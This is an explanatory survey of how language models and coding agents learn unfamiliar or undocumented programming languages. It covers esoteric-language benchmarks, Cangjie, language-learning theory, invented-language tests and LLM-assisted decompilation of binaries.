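| Graded attempts | one, or one plus up to five revisions | up to three |
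| Feedback from graded tests | none, or inputs, expected outputs and actual outputs | how many of the six tests passed |
| Length | 32,000 tokens per answer | 32,000 tokens per turn, over many turns |
| Language guide | documentation with worked examples | reference card with common patterns and pitfalls |
| Sampling | nearly deterministic | each harness's default |

One of these differences made the agents' task harder, because they had to invent their own test inputs. In EsoLang-Bench, a model that received feedback saw which inputs its program had failed on and the correct output for each.

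Only GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 took part in both studies. Counting each model's best method in EsoLang-Bench, GPT-5.4 went from 16 solved problems to 319 out of 320 in the four languages they share. Kimi went from 3 to 36, and 25 of those were in Whitespace. The new conditions were thus worth far more to one model than to the other. (The settings list Kimi's model identifier as "kimi-k2-thinking", so it isn't entirely clear which Moonshot model ran.)

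Python scores would not have predicted this. The same six models score between 73.0% and 79.6% on SWE-bench Verified, where Kimi, at 76.8%, is ahead of both Haiku and GPT-5.4 mini. Opus and Sonnet are less than half a point apart on that benchmark but about 21 points apart on the esoteric languages.

GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 date from early 2026. GPT-5.4 missed only one problem in the agent version of the test, so that version can measure little improvement in later models. Sharma and Chopra plan a first update for November 2026, with at least 40 unpublished problems and possibly another language.

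### Programs that write programs

The strongest agents often avoided writing Brainfuck at all. They wrote programs in Python whose output was Brainfuck, which Sharma and colleagues call metaprogramming. Here is a one-line example that generates a program to print "Hi":

```python
print("".join("[-]" + "+" * ord(c) + "." for c in "Hi"))
```

In Brainfuck, `[-]` sets the current memory cell to zero, each `+` adds one to it, and `.` prints the character with that number. Python's `ord` gives the number for each character, which is 72 for "H" and 105 for "i". The line therefore prints `[-]`, 72 plus signs and a `.`, then `[-]`, 105 plus signs and another `.`. To print a different text, one can change the text in quotation marks instead of counting the plus signs again by hand.

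One of the easy problems, reading two integers and printing their sum, shows the advantage better. A Brainfuck cell holds a number from 0 to 255, and input arrives one character at a time, so "999" is read as three separate character codes. The tests include 999 + 1 and −50 + −25. A correct program therefore has to store numbers as separate digits, carry from one digit to the next, and keep track of signs, all without named variables.

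Opus 4.6 first wrote a 1,884-byte Brainfuck program directly, and it failed. It then wrote a small Python library that tracked the pointer's position, named memory cells, and had functions for copying, comparing and adding numbers. The library generated a 24,500-byte Brainfuck program that passed all six tests. Opus reused the library for later problems, and when a generated program failed, it could fix the Python and generate the program again. GPT-5.4 built a library with much the same structure, though the instructions had not suggested this method.

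Sharma and colleagues tested how much the generators mattered by having the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly. Opus fell from 64 solved problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both also did much worse when they wrote Befunge-98 directly. Python was not essential, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 Brainfuck problems with generators in JavaScript and 79 with generators in Rust, while Opus solved 63 and 55.

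To stop the agents from running generators in the ablation, however, Sharma and colleagues also took away the shell. Some of the drop may come from losing the shell's other uses, such as running scripts that test a program on many inputs. An ablation that kept the shell and banned only generated code would separate the two effects. GPT-5.4 still solved 29 Brainfuck problems by hand, compared with five in EsoLang-Bench, where it had five rounds of feedback. Its score rose from 5 to 29 with an agent's other advantages, and then to 79 with generators and a shell.

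Sharma and colleagues limit the claim to Brainfuck and Befunge-98, on the grounds that programs in Whitespace and Shakespeare are often short enough to write directly. That seems too cautious for Whitespace. They note in their appendix that ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt its invisible code, and the strong agents built a generator for it before attempting the first problem.

### Passing the method on

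If metaprogramming works so well, weaker agents might only need to hear about it. Sharma and colleagues wrote a summary of Opus's approach and added it to the instructions of three other agents. It advised them to generate the code from Python, store numbers as decimal digits, and test with negative and very large values. In a further condition, the agents also received helper code from the strong agents' sessions, but no solved problems. The figures are again problems solved out of 80:

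| Agent | Language | Alone | With advice | With advice and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Haiku 4.5 | Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice alone made almost no difference. With the helper code, Sonnet matched Opus in Brainfuck and overtook it in Befunge-98. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could apparently use working tools but not build reliable ones from a description. Haiku could do neither. The helper code came from sessions on the same 80 problems, so it was well suited to them. For Brainfuck, it included functions for decimal arithmetic and printing numbers, which many of the problems need.

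The Befunge-98 result is harder to explain. The only helper code for that language was a small simulator, and the agents already had an interpreter they could run as often as they liked. Perhaps they benefited from reading the simulator's source, which sets out the language's rules exactly, in Python.

More computing effort did not make up for the lack of a method. Sharma and colleagues capped the number of interpreter runs per problem at 3, 5, 15 or 30, or left it unlimited. As the cap rose, Opus solved more problems in both languages, Sonnet improved only in Befunge-98, and Haiku's scores stayed low. Opus solved all of the first 20 Befunge-98 problems with about half the tokens Sonnet used.

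### Are esoteric languages hard for everyone?

Low scores might reflect how awkward these languages are rather than how unfamiliar they are. Brainfuck's inventor wanted a language with the smallest possible compiler, and most programmers would struggle with it too.

Sharma and Chopra have two replies. The first is that one of them wrote solutions to most of the problems in all five languages, using only an interpreter and the documentation that the models received. This shows that those problems can be solved with that documentation. It doesn't show how people compare with models, and Sharma and Chopra say they have no human baseline. He could also run and correct his programs, so his situation was closer to the agents' than to that of a model with one attempt.

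Their other reply is that models do well on tasks that are much harder in other respects. AI systems have solved olympiad mathematics problems and improved on long-standing results in algorithms, so difficulty alone should not push scores close to zero. But skill at finding the clever idea that an olympiad problem requires may not carry over to writing thousands of Brainfuck symbols without an error. Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that only a controlled experiment could establish the cause of the low scores. It would use an invented language and vary how much of it the models saw in training.

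The agent study suggests that awkwardness is a large part of the problem, at least in Brainfuck. GPT-5.4 solved 79 problems with generators, compared with 29 without them. The generators don't add to what it learned about Brainfuck in training, but they take over the counting and the tracking of memory cells. A Python generator would presumably make Brainfuck easier for a person too. The objection does affect the comparison with human ability, which would require people to attempt the same problems under the same conditions. But the fact that people also find some languages hard makes little difference to whether AI systems can handle any language.

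### A new language for ordinary software

A new language for everyday software, with a full manual but little public code, is a more typical case than an esoteric language. In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested models on Cangjie, a general-purpose language that the Chinese company Huawei released in June 2024. Cangjie is statically typed, so the compiler checks whether each value is of the right kind (such as a number or text) before the program runs.

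Their benchmark has three parts. The models write 155 functions adapted from HumanEval, translate 165 Java programs into Cangjie, and repair 32 faulty Cangjie programs. Each model worked on its own from the task description, and also as part of an agent that could consult the manual and run code. The agent's tools let it:

- view the manual's table of contents and open a section
- search the manual by meaning, since a newcomer may not know Cangjie's own terms
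- look up a data type and the operations it supports
- run any piece of code and see the result or the compiler's error message
- submit a solution to a set of public tests

The agent had up to 15 turns and stopped when its solution passed the public tests. Hidden tests then decided the score. The figures are percentages of problems solved:

| Model | Writing, alone | Writing, agent | Translation, alone | Translation, agent | Repair, alone | Repair, agent |
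|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.2 | 63.2 | 0.0 | 64.2 | 56.3 | 71.9 |
| Qwen3-Max | 7.7 | 73.5 | 0.0 | 72.1 | 62.5 | 81.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.2 | 81.9 | 33.9 | 76.4 | 65.6 | 90.6 |

The repair scores start higher because the faulty program already shows the model what Cangjie looks like. Claude scored 45.2% when writing programs without any help, which suggests that it had seen a fair amount of Cangjie in training, although Shen and colleagues describe even the latest models' exposure as minimal. The results for DeepSeek and Qwen are therefore better evidence of learning from the manual.

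Almost all the difficulty in Cangjie was in producing valid code. When Claude worked alone, only 49.7% of its functions compiled, but about nine in ten of those were correct. In Brainfuck, the models tended to write valid programs that did the wrong thing. Cangjie has ordinary loops and functions but many names and rules to look up, while Brainfuck's rules fit on a page but are hard to apply.

With Qwen3-Max, the full agent solved 73.5% of the writing problems. Removing either the search tool or the ability to run and submit code lowered this to 53.5%. Removing the data type lookup lowered it to 57.4%, and removing the table of contents lowered it to 65.8%. The data type lookup is specific to Cangjie, so part of the agent's success depends on work that someone would have to repeat for another language.

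Qwen scored 52.9% when it could search the manual up to five times and then had to write one answer without running it. The agent scored almost the same when it could not run code. In this experiment, neither the manual nor the compiler could replace the other.

Shen and colleagues also compared the agents with two smaller models adapted to Cangjie through further training. A 6.7-billion-parameter model solved 34.8% of the writing problems, and a model with about 7 billion parameters solved 61.2% of the translation problems. Shen and colleagues conclude that learning during the task works better than fine-tuning, but the comparison is uneven because their agents used far larger models. The smaller translation model came within about three percentage points of the DeepSeek agent, and 85.5% of its programs compiled, a higher share than for any of the agents. The comparison did not include a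 large fine-tuned model with access to the agents' tools, which might do better than either approach.

### Does a translator make every language learnable?

One argument from metaprogramming is that an agent only needs to write one correct translator to learn a new language. Suppose the agent can solve a problem in Python and can write a translator from Python, or from some simpler notation, to the target language. If the translator preserves what each program does, the agent can solve in the target language whatever it can solve in Python. The target language only has to be Turing-complete, so that an equivalent program always exists.

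Compilers work on this principle, and few programmers who use one could write the machine code themselves. Sharma and colleagues' results support the argument when the problems are short and the agents are strong. The agents didn't need a full translator, because a library of building blocks was enough. But Haiku was given the advice and still failed, which shows that knowing the argument isn't enough to write the translator.

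Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on how many programs one needs. Let T be the cost of building the translator, f the cost of each program with it, and d the cost of writing each program directly. For n programs, the translator is cheaper if:

T + n × f < n × d, or n > T / (d − f)

If building the translator takes as much work as writing ten programs directly, and each program written with it takes a fifth as much work as a direct one, the translator saves work overall from the thirteenth program on. An agent with 80 problems in one workspace has good reason to build one, but an agent with a single small task may not. If the agent cannot write the program directly, the translator is worth building even for a single program.

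The generated Brainfuck programs can be long and slow. A Python program can read two integers and print their sum in about 45 characters, while Opus's Brainfuck program for the same job is more than 500 times as long. Brainfuck is slow because moving a number from one memory cell to another means subtracting one from the first and adding one to the second until the first reaches zero, so moving 200 takes 200 rounds. None of the reported solutions in the agent study reached the limit of 10 million steps per run, but the problems were small, and a large simulation might take far too long.

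Translation is less attractive for a language that people use at work. A company that adopts Cangjie wants code that its engineers can read and change, and mechanically translated code tends to keep the idioms of the original language. Such code may pass every test that checks only output without using the new language's strengths, so it would not count as exploiting the language in the everyday sense. Turing-completeness also doesn't guarantee that a program can do more than calculate outputs from inputs, such as open a network connection or draw a window, and some useful languages, including many for configuration files, are not Turing-complete.

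Wu and colleagues' agents sometimes wrote a Python prototype before their OCaml program, which is a milder form of the same detour. For most of those models, OCaml's unfamiliarity led to higher token use rather than lower accuracy.

The argument also depends on the agent knowing the target language's rules. A translator that gets one instruction wrong will produce faulty programs whenever it uses that instruction. The agents in these experiments had an interpreter and a reference card or manual. Without documentation, they would have to work out the rules before they could translate anything.

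## Can a model work out a language that nobody has documented?

Decades before language models existed, mathematicians studied how to infer a language's rules from examples and experiments. Some of their results apply to any learner, human or machine. More recent tests use invented languages and altered rules to measure how well models do this in practice.

### A language with three instructions

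Suppose a language works on a pile of numbers and has only three instructions. `put` places a number on top of the pile. `big` prints "yes" if the top number is greater than 10, and "no" otherwise. `zap` removes the top two numbers and puts one number back, but the learner doesn't know how `zap` calculates it.

Call the top number b and the one below it a. The learner has eight hypotheses about `zap`, all equally likely, and runs this program to test them:

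```
put 3
put 5
zap
big
```

| Hypothesis | Result for 3 and 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8 | no |
| 2 × a | 6 | no |
| 2 × b | 10 | no |
| a × a | 9 | no |
| a × b | 15 | yes |
| b × b | 25 | yes |
| b to the power a | 125 | yes |
| a to the power b | 243 | yes |

Either output rules out four hypotheses. If the program prints "no", the learner can try 6 and 1 next. This second program prints "yes" under the hypotheses 2 × a and a × a, and "no" under a + b and 2 × b. A third program then distinguishes the remaining two. If the first program prints "yes", trying 4 and 2 next splits the other four hypotheses two and two, and a third program again distinguishes the remaining pair.

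No choice of two yes-or-no probes could always have been enough. With k probes there are at most 2^k different series of answers. If there are more hypotheses than that, at least two of them predict the same series, and the learner can't tell them apart. To be sure of identifying one of n hypotheses, the learner therefore needs:

k ≥ log2(n)

For eight hypotheses this gives three probes, and the number grows slowly as hypotheses are added. A language with 20 unknown instructions and eight hypotheses for each has 8^20 possible sets of rules, about a billion billion, but 60 probes are enough if the learner can test each instruction separately and each probe rules out half of the remaining hypotheses for that instruction.

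Most interpreters print more than "yes" or "no". If `big` printed the number itself, the first program would have settled the question, because all eight results differ. But some hypotheses are much harder to tell apart. Suppose `zap` adds its two numbers unless the top one is a secret value between 1 and 1,000,000. Each probe then tests only one value, so finding the secret one could take up to 999,999 probes instead of 20.

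The correct rule may also be missing from the list. All eight hypotheses assume that the result depends only on a and b. If `zap` adds the first time a program uses it and multiplies after that, the three short programs above will suggest addition and give the learner no reason to doubt it.

### Learning from sample programs alone

E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper "Language Identification in the Limit" studies a learner that sees only examples. Gold defines a language as a set of strings, such as all the valid programs. The learner receives one string after another and guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if, after some finite time, its guess is correct and never changes again, though it doesn't have to detect when this happens.

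Gold compared two kinds of evidence. A "text" contains only valid strings, and every valid string eventually appears in it. An "informant" contains both valid and invalid strings, labeled as such. He showed that a learner can identify any context-sensitive language from an informant, a class that includes the grammars of most programming languages. No learner can identify every regular language from a text, even though regular languages are a much simpler class.

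Nested brackets show why. Suppose a language allows brackets inside brackets, and the learner has seen examples up to three levels deep. The limit might be three levels or any higher number, or there might be no limit. If the learner guesses that there is no limit and the limit is really three, no valid example will ever contradict the guess. If it always guesses the deepest level seen so far and the language has no limit, it will keep changing its guess forever. Gold's proof shows that every strategy based only on valid examples fails for at least one of these languages. If the learner also saw a program with four levels being rejected, it would know that the limit is three.

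A model that has only a collection of working programs can see what the language allows, but it can't directly see what the language forbids. An interpreter fills this gap by rejecting invalid programs. It also helps the model work out semantics, because if a program in a deterministic language prints 8, any set of rules that predicts another output is wrong.

Gold's positive result is less useful than it sounds. The learner can go through all possible grammars in a fixed order and always guess the first that fits the evidence. It will eventually reach the correct one, but it may have to reject an astronomical number of grammars first.

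### Learning by asking questions

A learner that can choose its own experiments may need far fewer of them. In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples*, Angluin (1987) let the learner ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete hypothesis and is either told that the hypothesis is correct or given a counterexample, a string that the hypothesis classifies wrongly. With both kinds of query, a learner can identify any regular language exactly.

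A regular language is one that a machine with a finite number of states can recognise. One example is the set of strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s, for which the machine needs only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far". Angluin's algorithm finds the states by comparing beginnings of strings. It treats two beginnings as leading to the same state until it finds an ending that makes one string valid and the other invalid. Once the table of beginnings and endings has no gaps or contradictions, the algorithm builds a machine from it and makes an equivalence query. Every counterexample reveals at least one more state, so a language whose smallest machine has n states takes at most n equivalence queries. The number of membership queries grows only polynomially with n and the length of the longest counterexample.

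Running a program to see whether an interpreter accepts it is a membership query. An equivalence query is harder to make, because someone who already knows the language would have to answer it. Learning from membership queries alone can take exponentially many attempts, for the same reason that the secret value in `zap` was hard to find. A machine that accepts only one 20-digit string of 0s and 1s has just 22 states, but a learner might have to try about a million strings to find it.

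Programming languages are also not regular, because a machine with a fixed number of states can't keep track of brackets nested to any depth. Every real computer has finite memory and is therefore a finite-state machine, but a single kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 possible states, so an algorithm whose work grows with the number of states is useless here. Tools that infer a grammar from which inputs an interpreter accepts or rejects work on small artificial grammars but still do poorly on real programming languages.

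### Why approximate learning changes the question

Gold and Angluin both required the learner to identify the language exactly, but a model that programs in an unfamiliar language can be useful even if it is wrong about some rare instruction. According to the course notes *Language Identification in the Limit* (Shafer, 2021), the limitations of Gold's definition help explain the design of its successor, Leslie Valiant's "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning from the 1980s. A PAC learner only has to be right on most cases, with high probability.

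In *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988), Angluin compared equivalence queries with this weaker standard. The connection is that random tests can stand in for an equivalence query. Suppose a hypothesis is wrong about a share ε of the programs that people write in the language. The chance that m randomly chosen programs all miss the error is (1 − ε)^m. To keep this below δ, the learner needs:

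m ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − ε)

With ε and δ both at 1%, 459 tests are enough. A hypothesis that is wrong about at least 1% of programs has less than a 1% chance of passing them all.

The guarantee covers only programs from the same source as the tests. A learner that tests its rules on simple exercises learns little about how well they work in a large application. The guarantee also offers little protection against attackers, who look for the unusual inputs that random tests tend to miss.

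Gold's theorem also requires a learner to succeed on every language in the class. A learner with good expectations about which languages are likely can do much better on those but fail on others. A language model's expectations come from training on other programming languages. They help if the new language resembles those languages and mislead the model if it doesn't. Gold's theorem also figures in a debate about children, who learn to speak without a list of ungrammatical sentences. Johnson (2004) describes an argument that they must therefore have an innate ability specific to language. Many people think the theorem makes that argument mathematically precise, though Johnson notes that views differ about what the theorem shows.

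So neither theorem shows whether a model can learn a particular undocumented language well enough to use it. That depends on the language, the model's priors and the probes it chooses.

### Why tests can't certify the rules

The rules a model infers might pass every test and still fail on the next program, because many different interpreters could produce the same results on a finite set of runs. For example, an interpreter could behave normally until some counter reaches a million.

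Reading the interpreter's source code isn't always enough to work out a language. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved a theorem that applies to every question about what programs compute, as opposed to how their code looks. The teaching notes *Rice's Theorem* state it in terms of equivalent programs, which finish on the same inputs and give the same results. If a set of programs contains either both or neither of any two equivalent programs, then no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it belongs to the set, unless the set is empty or contains every program.

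Suppose the model writes its inferred rules as an interpreter. Rice's theorem applies to the set of programs equivalent to that interpreter, so no algorithm can decide for every interpreter whether it follows the inferred rules. A general method for choosing a finite set of tests that guarantees equivalence would provide such an algorithm, so that method can't exist either.

The theorem rules out a method that always works, but proofs are still possible in particular cases. For example, if an instruction takes two one-byte numbers and nothing else affects its result, a computer can check all 65,536 possible inputs. The hard part is establishing that nothing else affects the result, which takes some knowledge of how the interpreter works.

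### Invented languages as a test

Researchers can test this directly by inventing languages that can't have been in the training data. In *CFLBench*, Rustagi, Sohn and colleagues created 19 small languages with the same short, assembly-like vocabulary. The languages differ in control flow, the rules that determine which instruction runs next. For example, `jump 3` might mean "go to line 3" in one language and "go forward three lines" in another, so a model can infer little about the rules from the words alone.

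The models received a handful of examples and could run programs, but could not see the interpreter's code. Each language came with four tasks. Two were "passive", meaning that a model could generalise directly from the examples. The other two were "active", and designed to reward a model for writing probe programs and revising its hypotheses. The figures are percentages:

| Model | Passive tasks | Active tasks |
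|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 94.7 | 60.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 94.7 | 42.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 84.2 | 31.6 |

Each language has two passive and two active tasks, so GPT-5.2's scores correspond to 36 of 38 passive tasks and 23 of 38 active ones. Opus 4.5 solved 16 active tasks. That seven-task difference could be due to chance, but all three models did much worse on active tasks than on passive ones.

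The passive scores show that these models could pick up new execution rules from a few examples, at least in very small languages. Rustagi and colleagues conclude that learning through interaction is a separate bottleneck. This is plausible, but the active tasks may simply have been harder. It is unclear from the scores whether the models chose uninformative probes, misread good ones, or stopped too early. One test would be to give a model the results of well-chosen probes and see whether its active score rises to the passive level. Rustagi and colleagues released the tasks and interpreters so others can study the models' strategies and failures.

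In *CodeARC*, Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier tests of a similar skill, working out a function from examples of its inputs and outputs. Those tests fixed the examples in advance and gave no feedback on wrong answers. The learner couldn't make either of Angluin's two kinds of query, so the tests couldn't measure how well it experiments.

### When familiar symbols change their meaning

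After working out a language's rules, a learner has to follow them, even where they conflict with languages it knows better. Researchers can test this separately by stating the rules in full and making some of them strange. *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a benchmark called PLSemanticsBench, which uses a very small version of C and includes the language's complete rules in the prompt, in mathematical notation.

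In one variant, familiar symbols swap meanings, so `+` subtracts, `-` adds, and `<` means "greater than". In another, characters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models rarely encounter, replace the usual operators and keywords. The main task is to predict the final value of every variable without running the program. Variable names are random strings, so they don't give hints as a name like `maxIter` would.

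Thimmaiah and colleagues first checked that the models could read the notation. Most of the 11 models were almost perfect at matching individual rules, including the altered ones, to English descriptions. Predicting what whole programs do was harder. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions for three of the best models when the rules describe one small step of execution at a time. People wrote the short programs, which have a median of 19 lines, and a program generator wrote the long ones, which have a median of 794 lines.

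| Model | Short, standard | Short, swapped | Short, new symbols | Long, standard | Long, swapped | Long, new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 | 55 | 17 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 | 69 | 39 | 47 |

The standard scores are weak evidence that a model follows the rules, since a model that has learned C can answer without them. With no rules in the prompt, Gemini still got 93% of the short programs and 73% of the long ones right.

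In nearly every case, models made more errors when familiar symbols such as `+` had swapped meanings than when the symbols were unknown. An unknown symbol has no familiar meaning for a model to fall back on. Reasoning step by step did not help weaker models handle swapped meanings. Llama 3.3 70B, prompted to reason this way, predicted 77% of the short programs correctly under standard rules and 2% under swapped ones.

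The form of the rules can also make a big difference. QwQ, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 7% on short swapped programs with the small-step rules, but 71% with rules in a different notation that combine several steps into one. Its failure with the small-step rules therefore doesn't mean it can't override its habits.

A model can follow strange rules almost perfectly, as Gemini did on short programs. Gemini did much worse on long programs, even under standard rules, so part of the problem is keeping track of a long calculation. But swapping the symbols lowered its score by another 30 points. In a stricter task, the models had to list every rule they applied and every intermediate state. Only four of the 11 models got any short programs completely right, and Gemini did best with 35%.

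In *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026) asked whether the earlier tasks were simply too long. Their task only requires a model to predict whether a program runs successfully or stops with an error and, if it stops, to name the rule the program broke. They took valid programs and inserted one of five errors, such as dividing by zero or using a variable before declaring it. When the meanings of `/` and `*` are swapped, `i / 0` is a valid multiplication and `i * 0` is an error.

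They also chose new symbols that each take up one token. In the earlier benchmark, the unfamiliar characters had roughly doubled the length of the longest programs in tokens, which could have made those programs harder regardless of what the symbols meant. The open-source models in the new test still did especially badly under altered rules, and worse as programs became more complex, so the extra length probably doesn't explain the whole effect. However, the new test did not include the proprietary models that had done best on the earlier benchmark.

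None of the models in either study could run code. An agent that can could write a small Python interpreter for the altered rules and use it to do the calculation, much as the agents in the Brainfuck experiments wrote generators. The agent would then have to get each rule right once, instead of at every step. These results are therefore better evidence about models reasoning without tools than about agents that have them. They still suggest that an agent should put its inferred rules into code and run them, because even a model that has understood the altered rules may revert to the original ones in a long program.

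### Programs with a private language inside

Some languages are undocumented because somebody wanted to keep them secret. For example, the private virtual machines that protect some binaries run bytecode, and they come with no public source code or manual. The engines behind Python, Ruby and PHP also use bytecode, as Zhang, Liu and Payer (2026) explain in *CrossFit*, but anyone can read those engines' source code.

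The `area` function shows the difference. In WebAssembly, the instructions to fetch both arguments and multiply them are these five bytes:

```
20 00 20 01 6c
```

The public specification explains that `20` fetches an argument and `6c` multiplies. A private machine could represent the same calculation as:

```
b7 01 b7 00 15
```

A standard analysis tool can display the machine code of the interpreter, but to the tool these five bytes are just data. Before an analyst, human or AI, can read them as a program, they have to recover:

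- where the bytecode is, and how its bytes divide into instructions and operands
- what storage the machine has, such as registers, memory or a pile of numbers
- what each instruction does to that storage
- how the machine chooses the next instruction, including jumps and function calls
- how the bytecode exchanges data with the rest of the program

At that point the analyst has, in effect, written the missing manual, and still has to work out what the program is for.

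The number of possible languages is enormous even if the designer invents nothing new. Suppose an analyst knows what all 256 instructions of a machine do, but not which byte stands for which instruction, so there are 256 × 255 × … × 1 possible assignments. By the formula above, identifying the right one takes at least 1,684 yes-or-no probes in the worst case.

The interpreter is inside the binary, so the analyst can read the machine code that carries out each instruction, whereas the models in CFLBench could only run programs and look at the results. Reading the code can reveal a special case that would take a million probes to find. But the code has no comments and probably no names, and its designer may have deliberately made it confusing. The analyst may also have only one program in the private language, which is very little evidence if they can't write and run others.

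The analyst can check the recovered rules by building a new interpreter from them, running the bytecode in both the new interpreter and the original, and comparing what happens. A mismatch shows that a rule is wrong, but a match supports only the rules for the instructions that ran. Code that runs only on a particular date or with a particular password stays untested until somebody finds the condition that triggers it.

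## How do language models help turn binaries back into source code?

Most binaries consist of machine code for a common processor, and the manufacturer's manual explains every instruction. But even a small program has thousands of instructions. A decompiler turns them into something like source code, which is much quicker to read. Conventional decompilers follow fixed rules, while newer ones use language models, which can also suggest names, types and a more natural structure.

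### What a compiler discards

This C function takes a payment from an account if the balance covers it. It returns 1 if the payment succeeds and 0 if it doesn't.

```c
struct account { int id; int balance; };

/* Take a payment if the account can cover it. */
int pay(struct account *a, int price) {
    if (a->balance < price)
        return 0;
    a->balance -= price;
    return 1;
}
```

A `struct` keeps several values next to each other in memory, here an account number and a balance. The expression `a->balance` means the balance of the account whose address is in `a`. A compiler might turn the function into this assembly:

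```
     mov  edx, [rdi+4]
     xor  eax, eax
     cmp  edx, esi
     jl   end
     sub  edx, esi
     mov  eax, 1
     mov  [rdi+4], edx
end: ret
```

The register `rdi` holds the account's address, and `esi` holds the price. The code reads the number stored four bytes after the address, sets the return value to 0, and compares the number with the price. If the number is smaller, `jl` jumps to the end. Otherwise, the code subtracts the price from the number, sets the return value to 1, and stores the new balance.

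The comment and the names `account`, `balance` and `price` are gone, and the `if` has become a jump. The only trace of the struct is the 4 in `[rdi+4]`, and nothing here shows what the first four bytes hold, because the function never uses `id`.

Different source programs can also produce identical machine code. A typical compiler produces the same six bytes for the `area` function whether the programmer uses `int` or `unsigned int`, a type without negative numbers. The two versions still differ in meaning, because C defines the result of a multiplication that is too large for the type only when the type is unsigned. Nobody can tell from those bytes which version the programmer wrote. As Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey and test of model-based decompilers, the practical goal is therefore readable code that behaves like the original.

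Optimisation, which makes programs faster or smaller, removes still more of the original structure. The compiler may repeat the body of a loop several times to save jumps, delete code that has no effect, or copy a short function into every place that calls it, after which the function may no longer exist separately in the binary.

### How conventional decompilers work

Two of the best-known decompilers are Ghidra, which the US National Security Agency publishes free of charge, and Hex-Rays, which is part of the commercial tool IDA Pro. They work in roughly the same steps:

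1. Disassembly splits the bytes into instructions. Instructions on desktop processors vary in length, and data can sit between them, so starting at the wrong byte gives nonsense.
2. Lifting translates the instructions into an intermediate notation that is the same for every type of processor.
3. Control-flow recovery divides the code into blocks that run from start to finish without a jump, and maps the jumps between them. In `pay`, one jump skips the block that subtracts the price, which is the pattern of an `if`. Where no pattern fits, the decompiler writes a `goto`, a bare jump that makes code hard to follow.
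4. Type recovery infers types from use. The code uses `rdi` as an address, so the first argument is probably a pointer. `jl` compares signed numbers, so the balance and the price are probably signed.
5. The decompiler prints the result as pseudocode that resembles C.

For a stripped copy of `pay`, Ghidra's output would look something like this:

```c
undefined8 FUN_00101139(long param_1, int param_2)
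{
  int iVar1;
  iVar1 = *(int *)(param_1 + 4);
  if (iVar1 < param_2) {
    return 0;
  }
  *(int *)(param_1 + 4) = iVar1 - param_2;
  return 1;
}
```

The logic is right, but a reader has to work out what the number at `param_1 + 4` represents. `undefined8` is Ghidra's placeholder for an eight-byte value of unknown type. C code that uses it won't compile unless someone defines it.

Conventional decompilers also make mistakes. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) cites D-Helix, a checking tool that flagged about 5% of functions (4,515 of about 93,000) as wrongly decompiled by Ghidra.

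### Two ways to use a language model

A language model could turn the Ghidra output into this:

```c
bool withdraw(Account *account, int amount) {
    if (account->balance < amount) {
        return false;
    }
    account->balance -= amount;
    return true;
}
```

This is close to what a programmer would write, but the names are guesses. A function that removes items from a warehouse's stock could compile to the same eight instructions. The model might find better evidence elsewhere in the binary, such as an error message about insufficient funds in the code that calls the function.

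In refinement, the model works from a conventional decompiler's output. An end-to-end model instead reads the assembly and writes the source code directly. To train one, researchers compile a large collection of source code and pair each function with its assembly. The model learns to predict the source one token at a time, much as in pretraining, but with the assembly included in its input.

SLaDe, an early end-to-end system from 2023, needed a separate model for each type of processor, according to *Statistical Analysis of Executability and Program Equivalence in Decompilation* (2026). LLM4Decompile followed in 2024 with open models of both designs, based on DeepSeek-Coder. The smallest end-to-end version had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 15 billion tokens from ExeBench, a collection of C functions that can be compiled and run. Radey and colleagues report that two common obfuscation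 techniques, which disguise a program's control flow, each cut LLM4Decompile's success rate by more than 70%.

### How to grade a decompiler

Kohli and colleagues counted 53 different measures in 22 papers. Most of them address one of these questions:

- Does the code compile? The recompilation rate is the share of functions that a standard compiler accepts. Analysts who want to patch or test a recovered program need this, as *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) notes.
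- Does it do the same thing? The re-execution rate is the share of functions that compile and also give the expected outputs on a set of tests.
- Does it look like the original? Edit similarity compares the two texts character by character.
- Are the names and types right? Accuracy here is the share of variables whose recovered name or type matches the original.
- Is it easy to read? The Relative Readability Index (R2I) combines features of the code's structure into a score.

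A recovered function can compile on its own but not work with the rest of the program, for example if the decompiler gives `pay` one argument and other code calls it with two. Kohli and colleagues therefore also count how often the function compiles together with the program that calls it. For their strictest measure, they recompile the function with the original compiler and settings and check whether the machine code is identical byte for byte. The best method passed this check 22% of the time. A correct function can still fail, because programs that behave identically often compile to different instructions.

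Edit similarity is usually:

edit similarity = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer text)

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The condition in `pay` is `a->balance < price`. If a model writes `a->balance <= price`, the code wrongly refuses a payment that would use up the whole balance. The two conditions are one edit apart and the longer has 19 characters, so the similarity is 0.95. Ghidra's condition, `iVar1 < param_2`, is correct, but its similarity is only 0.22 because it is 14 edits from the original, which has 18 characters.

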